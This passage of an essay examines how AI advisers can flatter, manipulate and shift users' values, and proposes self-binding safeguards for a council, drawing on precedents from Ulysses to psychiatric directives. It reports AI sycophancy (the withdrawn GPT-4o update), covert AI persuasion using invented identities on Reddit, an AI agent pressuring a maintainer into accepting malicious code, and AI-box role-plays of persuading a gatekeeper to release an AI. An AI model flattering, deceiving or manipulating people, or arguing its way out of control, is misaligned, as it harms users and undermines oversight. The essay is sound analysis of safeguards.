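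In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential, and to those in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when there were signs that someone had acted against her values or made a judgment that wasn't really hers. But the researchers recognised many of those cases from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", so we would expect low ratings. Someone who regretted a message a year later, or never, would not have been identified this way.

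Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations. Anthropic can't tell whether this happened because Claude changed, its users changed, or people began rating different kinds of conversation.

According to Platformer, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15 per cent show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These estimates are hard to compare with Anthropic's figures, which are for conversations rather than people, and they do not show whether ChatGPT affected the users' condition.

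### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

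The update generally did well in automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured flattery, even though the company told models to avoid it in its Model Spec. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, as people often like flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed that vague impression against the good results from the other tests and released the update.

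OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was praising almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 10,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 50,000 complaints.

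So the same public that gave the update good ratings on average also exposed its problem. Complaints can reveal a problem that an average hides, but the council has only twelve members who could complain. ChatGPT's users could also compare the new model with the one they had used a week earlier, and their own conversations with other people's. If the council's adviser had flattered its members from the first day, they would have no earlier version to compare it with. They might also not realise that they had the same problem if it flattered each of them differently.

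### Delusions and dependence after long use

Flattery is especially dangerous for people who are losing touch with reality. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. An AI labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' majority judgment 78 per cent of the time in a sample they checked. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages flattered or affirmed the user, and 37.5 per cent attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages.

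Many of the 19 people came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The logs therefore show what such conversations are like, but not how common they are or whether the chatbots caused the delusions. Most of the conversations involved GPT-4o, but *DelusionEval* (2026) found that newer chatbots also behaved in ways typical of delusional spirals. It tested them using transcripts from 18 people who had been through such spirals.

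Hospital records give some idea of how often doctors see such cases. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, or 0.013 per cent. For 17 of the 28, this was a first psychotic episode. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new symptoms in three people who were previously healthy.

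The true number is probably higher, because the count includes only cases in which a clinician learned about the chatbot and wrote it down. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. Bergson and colleagues say that their estimate converges with OpenAI's 0.07 per cent, but the two figures measure such different things that the agreement is weak confirmation.

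Sometimes other people discover the problem first. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. After confiscating her phone, they found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months, some suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not slept for a week, so it is unclear how much the chatbot contributed.

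Far more people may become dependent on a chatbot without losing touch with reality, and researchers can study this dependence in randomised trials. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports on 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned to discuss personal matters, preference for human support fell by 10.3 per cent and preference for AI support rose by 11.6 per cent. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial with the same daily routine and concludes that such support shifts people's preferences even when they haven't chosen it. A council could therefore create some dependence just by requiring its members to talk to the adviser every day about what they value.

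People can also become more attached to an AI while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which this happened with AI designed to seek a relationship with its users. The researchers point out that the same thing happens in healthy human relationships as the novelty wears off. But it means a council couldn't measure its adviser's hold over members by asking how much they liked talking to it.

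Evidence from longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically but could not know how the others were doing. Loneliness may be a cause of companion use as well as an effect. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites earlier research in which lonely people turned to AI companions, which could then deepen their isolation with continued use.

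Dependence on the adviser may make its advice harder for the council to resist. In the Claude conversations, signs that distortion had happened were most strongly associated with emotional attachment to the AI and with treating it as an authority. A member who felt attached to the adviser might also find it harder to take a break from it, which is one of the simpler safeguards.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

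Researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike users of Claude or ChatGPT, did not know they were talking to an AI. The experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to The Decoder, the researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments. A delta is a symbol that the person who posted the opinion awards to a comment that changed their view. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that some of the accounts falsely claimed to be, for example, a sexual assault survivor or a trauma counsellor.

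The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment in April 2025. Reddit's chief legal officer said neither the moderators nor the company had known about it in advance. Some members may have suspected individual accounts, but the experiment still ran for months.

The experiment had serious ethical faults. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and the AI accounts used invented trauma to influence strangers. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. The researchers then decided not to publish their results, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

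PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* repeats the most striking claim, from *New Scientist*, that the AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. No finished paper supports it. A fair comparison would need people and AI to answer similar posts with similar effort, and most people who comment on a forum are not trying as hard as they can. The forum also attracts people who are willing to change their minds, and a delta, which users award when a comment changes their view, doesn't show whether the change lasted.

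The experiment is more useful as evidence about detection. Everyone who awarded a delta had noticed that a comment influenced them and had said so publicly, but they apparently didn't know that the comment came from an AI in a persuasion experiment. Noticing influence is therefore not enough to protect people if they are wrong about its source. The count of deltas also leaves out anyone whose opinion changed without their noticing.

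### Who notices influence, and which cases go unrecorded

Some people catch an AI that is trying to deceive them. In July 2026, during a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* says the investigation found no resulting harm, but that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

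The maintainer was in a good position to resist, because checking proposed code is part of a maintainer's job and an expert can often tell when code is malicious. Council members assessing a thousand-year charter have no comparable way to check it. They would also be hearing from an adviser they trusted, whereas the maintainer was dealing with strangers.

None of these studies can establish how often people notice influence in ordinary use, because that would require counting the cases people miss. The Claude conversations suggest that noticing is uncommon, at least within a single conversation. Users rarely challenged the AI's moral verdicts, and most of those who had adopted false beliefs continued to express them rather than regret. People seem to notice most readily when something goes wrong quickly, such as when an AI-drafted message damages a relationship. Otherwise, the person who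 notices is often someone with another point of comparison, such as a parent, a tester who knows how the model usually behaves, or a user who remembers last week's version.

A case enters the record only if somebody notices the influence, connects it to the AI and reports it. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of crude flattery and 1,000 of subtle steering, and people notice 20 per cent of the flattery and 1 per cent of the steering. If they connect half of the cases they notice to the AI and report a fifth of those, the record will contain 20 cases of flattery and one of steering. A reader would wrongly conclude that flattery was twenty times as common as steering.

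The council could estimate how many slanted consultations it was missing by having two groups search separately. Suppose its members identify 40, a team reading all the transcripts identifies 60, and 12 are on both lists. The team has found 12 of the members' 40 cases, or 30 per cent. If its 60 cases are also 30 per cent of all cases, there are 200 in total, of which the two groups together have found 88. This assumes that every case they identified was genuine and that the two groups' chances of spotting a case were independent. If both groups tend to miss the same kinds of cases, such as selective briefings, the true total is higher.

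## Cases of people and institutions binding themselves in advance

If council members often fail to notice an adviser's influence, they could decide before that influence begins what they will later allow themselves to do. People have long bound themselves in this way against illness, temptation and political passion, so there is some evidence of when it works.

### Ulysses and the Russian nobleman

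In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. The political theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) distinguishes people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use. Ulysses bound himself because he expected the song to be irresistible, and his devices were rope and wax. He needed both, because a crew that heard the song would have steered for the rocks.

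In the essay *Ulysses Unbound*, which shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They can tell fairly easily. Everyone knew in advance that the Sirens' song was deadly, its effect ended once the ship had passed, and Ulysses was then glad that nobody had untied him. A council member whose values have changed over a year of conversation with an AI adviser may show no such signs. She is calm and has reasons for her views, and the change may never wear off.

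A case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is closer to hers. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks her to revoke it, and in middle age he does ask.

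Parfit notes that most of us think a person of sound mind can always release us from a promise we made to him. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to disregard any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A smoker who begs for the cigarettes he told you to withhold is different, because addiction clouds his judgement. The nobleman's judgement is not clouded, but Parfit explains that his wife may see the idealistic young man to whom she made her promise as an earlier self who has ceased to exist, so the older man cannot release her from it.

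Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that if the two selves are that separate, the young man had no right to give away the older man's land. By Beck's estimate, his wife has also lived through about twenty years since then, so she may be a new self who never made the promise. A council that appoints guardians for its values faces a practical version of this second problem, since the guardians' values may change.

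Parfit's case also leaves open whether the older man is wrong. The young man calls his later self corrupted before knowing what that self will learn. The older man may have grown greedy, or he may have found, after twenty years among the peasants, that moneylenders would soon take the land from them. The device also works equally well for good and bad ideals. A young nobleman who believed in serfdom could sign a similar document to stop himself from growing kinder, and a loyal wife would then preserve an injustice.

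### Directives written before an illness

Some people with bipolar disorder refuse treatment while manic and regret it later. A self-binding directive lets them consent in advance to compulsory treatment. As *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains, they cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the answers of 565 people in a British survey. Of these, 82 per cent endorsed such directives, and most supporters said illness distorted their thinking. Of the 65 who rejected them, 26 said their thinking when unwell could be valid. Only 5.6 per cent of those invited completed the survey, so supporters may be overrepresented. But 62 per cent of those who gave reasons had been in hospital for their mental health, and many could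 compare their judgement during an episode with their judgement after it. Council members, however, would have no experience of recovering from an adviser's influence.

In the Netherlands, where the law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, clinicians and a court decide whether to put one into effect. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people, nearly all of whom had used or worked with one. They found that a crisis can develop in a couple of days, faster than a court authorises treatment. One hospital ward learned of a patient's directive a week after admitting her. In another case, a patient's sister warned clinicians that the patient was becoming ill, but they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong. Within weeks, it was clear that the sister was right. The sister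 had been there during an earlier episode, and a guardian who knew the council members before they met the adviser might have a similar advantage.

A French trial of ordinary advance directives, which record a patient's wishes without binding her, gives better evidence about results. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) randomly offered 196 of 394 people with severe mental illness help in writing one. Over the next year, 27.0 per cent of those offered help were compulsorily admitted, compared with 39.9 per cent of the others. Yet only 29 of those offered help used a directive in a crisis, and clinicians followed it in 22 cases. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from discussing the warning signs in advance.

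These directives also raise a problem of authority. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that such contracts usually apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent. The council's rules would also apply to competent people, since a member who has changed her mind about the launch isn't ill.

### Savings, gambling and purchases

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), tested self-binding with a bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 clients an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or amount they had chosen. It paid no extra interest, and 202 clients (28.4 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among all clients offered the account than in the control group.

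Most of these savers also bought a locked money box, and only the bank had the key. They could have got round the rules by breaking the box, or by borrowing money for five minutes to reach their target. The researchers found no evidence that anyone borrowed this way. The bank allowed withdrawals for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but only with documents such as a hospital bill. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

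Later results were less encouraging. In the experiment reported in *When Commitment Fails* (John 2020), low-income savers chose both a savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Average savings rose, but 55 per cent of the savers defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, John's review of similar studies found that often more than half of those who adopted a commitment failed to follow through. A council that chooses its own restrictions could also make them too weak, by underestimating how persuasive its AI adviser will be.

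Problem gamblers can ask companies to turn them away. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme bans them from licensed online gambling for at least six months, and they can't cancel the ban early. The companies enforce the ban, but gamblers can still use unlicensed websites or betting shops, which it doesn't cover. Robert Ladouceur and colleagues surveyed people who had excluded themselves from a casino in Quebec, and reported in 2000 that about a third of those with an earlier ban had returned to the casino during that ban. The council's adviser could get around a similar ban by reaching a member through a colleague who still talks to it.

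With a cooling-off period, a purchase stands unless the buyer cancels it, and very few buyers do. The council could reverse the default, so that a decision to launch lapses unless the members vote for it again.

### Constitutions that are hard to amend

Elster once saw constitutions as a way for a people to bind itself, but he changed his mind under the influence of the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who wrote, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. The council's charter would mostly bind settlers who had no vote on it, so limits on the council's power need a separate justification from limits on the settlers' power.

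Amending the United States Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so thirteen of the fifty states can block any change. Only 27 amendments have been ratified. But judges and officials can change what the existing words mean in practice, which is often easier than amending them. *Parchment and Politics* asks what could bind a political community as the ropes bound Ulysses, and why a popular president would obey a limit that stood in his way. Nothing physically forces him to obey the text, so other powerful people have to be willing to enforce it.

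Germany's Weimar constitution allowed amendments by a two-thirds vote. In March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The government had already arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers were in the building during the vote. The two-thirds rule was still in force, but the government had changed who could vote and made it dangerous to vote no. An adviser could weaken the council's rule more gently, for example by persuading two likely opponents of the launch that they were too tired to continue.

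### The AI-box role-plays

A few people have also tested their resolve against a simulated AI. In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky offered to play a superintelligent AI locked in a computer, against people who were sure they would never let it out. He and the other player, called the gatekeeper, typed messages to each other for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep engaging but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or favours in return for his release.

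The first two gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for larger sums, won one, lost two and then stopped. Three releases in five games is compatible with a true release rate from about 15 to 95 per cent.

The games are weak evidence in other ways too. The players kept the transcripts secret, so nobody else can check what persuaded the gatekeepers. One gatekeeper might have decided, for instance, that losing would make people take the danger more seriously. The gatekeepers were volunteers with an unusual interest in AI, and no real AI escaped when they lost. A man played the AI, so the games can't show what a superhuman persuader would achieve. Other people have played since, with some gatekeepers releasing the AI and others refusing, but releases are probably more likely to become known because they are surprising and make better stories.

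If the players' reports are accurate, a sincere resolution can fail within an evening even when keeping it only requires typing "no". Nothing prevented the gatekeeper from hearing the arguments or from letting the AI out.

### Rules for a council that expects to be influenced

The council could apply these lessons before its first briefing.

Each member could write down what she values, how sure she is, and what would count as a good reason to change her mind. The nobleman could have told his wife to release him if he came to believe that the gift would harm the peasants, but not if he had simply come to enjoy being rich. She could then have judged his reason for changing, which is more informative than the change itself. An adviser might still supply a false reason that met the condition, so somebody would have to check whether the reason was true.

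A waiting period should also be a break from the adviser. In the contests with expert persuaders, most of the AI's effect had faded after five to ten months. In the earlier voting example, the launch passed about 89 per cent of the time when the adviser had raised each member's chance of voting for it to 90 per cent, and about 8 per cent of the time when that chance was 60 per cent. If the launch has to pass one vote before a year without contact and another after it, and the year lowers each member's chance to 60 per cent, it passes both about 7 per cent of the time, assuming the votes are otherwise independent. The real figure would be higher, since people tend to stand by votes they have cast. The break has to apply to every member, because any who still talk to the adviser will pass its arguments on to the others.

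The council could require ten votes to change the ten-vote rule, so that a bare majority could not repeal it, and have any change take effect a year later. Three votes could be enough to stop or postpone a launch. The lower threshold makes sense if the council can reconsider a postponement but not a launch.

A panel with no contact with the adviser would be like Ulysses's crew, who had wax in their ears. The council would choose the panel's members in advance and give them the proposed charter, the original research and the values that everyone recorded at the start. Members should not read the adviser's briefings or discuss the launch with the council, who could repeat the adviser's best arguments. The panel could have the power to block a proposal but not to make one, so anyone who gained control of it could cause delay but could not launch the ships. However, its isolation would also keep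 it from hearing a good argument that only the adviser had found.

Physical limits on irreversible acts come closest to Ulysses's rope, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion at the time. The council could first send one ship that can still turn back. It could also give every charter an expiry date, or have another body hold the fuel and release it only after both votes.

### When to block a change of values

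Suppose the council began with the principle that no settlers should live under a charter they can't amend, and now wants to drop that principle. The change is sound with probability *q*. Compared with keeping the principle, dropping it gains *B* if the change is sound and loses *L* if it isn't. The expected gain is *qB* and the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*L*, so the council should block the change when (1 − *q*)*L* exceeds *qB*.

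If *q* is 0.9, *B* is 10 and *L* is 1,000, the expected gain is 0.9 × 10, or 9, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000, or 100, so the council should block the change even though it is 90 per cent likely to be right. Adopting it at once would be justified only if *q* exceeded 1,000/1,010, or about 99 per cent.

Delay and independent review can alter this result by removing unsound changes before the council adopts them. In the table, a year's wait reduces the benefit of a sound change from 10 to 9, and four in five unsound changes lose their support during that year. An independent panel approves 90 per cent of sound changes and 5 per cent of unsound ones. All these rates are invented.

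| What the council does | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the change at once | 9.0 | 100 | −91.0 |
| Waits a year | 8.1 | 20 | −11.9 |
| Asks an independent panel | 8.1 | 5 | +3.1 |
| Waits a year, then asks the panel | 7.3 | 1 | +6.3 |
| Asks a panel that approves half of unsound changes | 8.1 | 50 | −41.9 |
| Adopts a reversible version, so that *L* is 20 | 9.0 | 2 | +7.0 |

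The wait alone isn't enough here, but the panel is enough if it rarely approves an unsound change. If its error rate were 10 per cent instead of 5, the expected loss would be 10 and the council should block the change. The fourth row also assumes that the wait and the panel catch different mistakes. If the unsound changes that survive a year are the ones that sound most convincing, the panel will probably miss more of them. Making the change reversible helps most in this example, and it doesn't require anyone to become better at judging arguments.

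An adviser trying to get the change approved could influence the numbers the members use to judge it. If it raised their estimate of *q* from 90 to 99.5 per cent, they would calculate an expected loss of 5 and a gain of almost 10, and adopt the change at once. Therefore, people outside the adviser's influence should estimate *q*, perhaps from how often similar changes have held up, and the council should fix *L* before anyone proposes a change.

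The formula can also favour changing the principle. If the old principle is disastrous, *B* may be as large as *L*. With both at 1,000, the expected gain is 900 and the expected loss is 100, so blocking the change would be a serious mistake.

### Letting the adviser hold people to their values

An adviser could also play the role of the nobleman's wife. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) describes a hypothetical personal AI adviser that models its user both as she is and as she wants to become, and gives advice meant to close the gap. Suppose it reminds a lapsed vegetarian of her ideal, and she replies that she no longer holds it. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, her values may have changed, or she may be making excuses for giving in to temptation.

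Lang proposes that an adviser respond to changes in a user's values through "co-reasoning", in which the two question each other and give reasons. A sudden, major and poorly explained change would need stronger justification than a small, well-explained one. The adviser could refuse to update its model of the user until she had supported the change, but it could not overrule her decisions. Lang rejects two alternatives as general policies. An adviser that "drops anchor" holds the user to the values she began with and may obstruct real growth, while one that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she says now and may indulge a passing weakness.

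This is a sensible way for an honest adviser to treat the council's members, but a poor safeguard against a dishonest one, because the adviser that may have changed a member's values also judges whether the change is genuine. It could question her doubts about the launch at length and accept her enthusiasm immediately. Requiring more proof of sudden changes would also give it a reason to steer her slowly.

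Lang recognises that a user may believe a false claim the adviser makes about her, and that the claim may then come true. He suggests that advisers should by default influence people as little as possible. He also notes that advertisers, friends and family already influence us, and that many separate personal advisers are less dangerous than one central system. The last point hardly applies to a council whose twelve members all consult the same adviser. The council could still use Lang's questions if someone from the isolated panel asked them.

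### Rules that come from the adviser or preserve a mistake

Self-binding is dangerous if the adviser helps to write the rules. Elster's chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza, who wrote that the Persian kings could not repeal their own established laws. In the biblical story Spinoza refers to, officials who want to destroy Daniel persuade King Darius to decree that, for thirty days, anyone who prays to a god or a man other than the king will be thrown to the lions. When the officials catch Daniel praying, Darius spends the rest of the day trying to save him, but he can't revoke the decree. The king's advisers had used the rule against repeal to stop him from correcting his mistake.

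Writing the rules before the first briefing reduces this risk, as long as the writers haven't relied on an earlier AI with the same bias. But the adviser may still influence how people interpret the rules. If the council has promised that every charter will have an amendment clause, the adviser might propose one that requires the consent of every living settler. That would technically keep the promise but make amendments practically impossible. The council could ask the isolated panel to settle such questions and record in advance some examples of what would not count.

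The adviser could also influence the choice of new guardians. If panel members serve for five years and the council picks their replacements, an adviser that has persuaded the council can eventually shape the panel too. The panel could choose its own successors, but then nobody could easily correct a panel that had gone wrong.

Even rules written without an adviser's influence can preserve their writers' errors. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, considers why a two-century-old constitutional framework should have so much power over people today. The American framers protected a great wrong when they barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people until 1808 and, in Article V, ruled out any amendment to that clause before then. Congress's ban took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day allowed, but by then traders had legally brought in tens of thousands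 of people. Article V still guarantees every state an equal vote in the Senate unless the state consents to lose it, and this guarantee has no expiry date.
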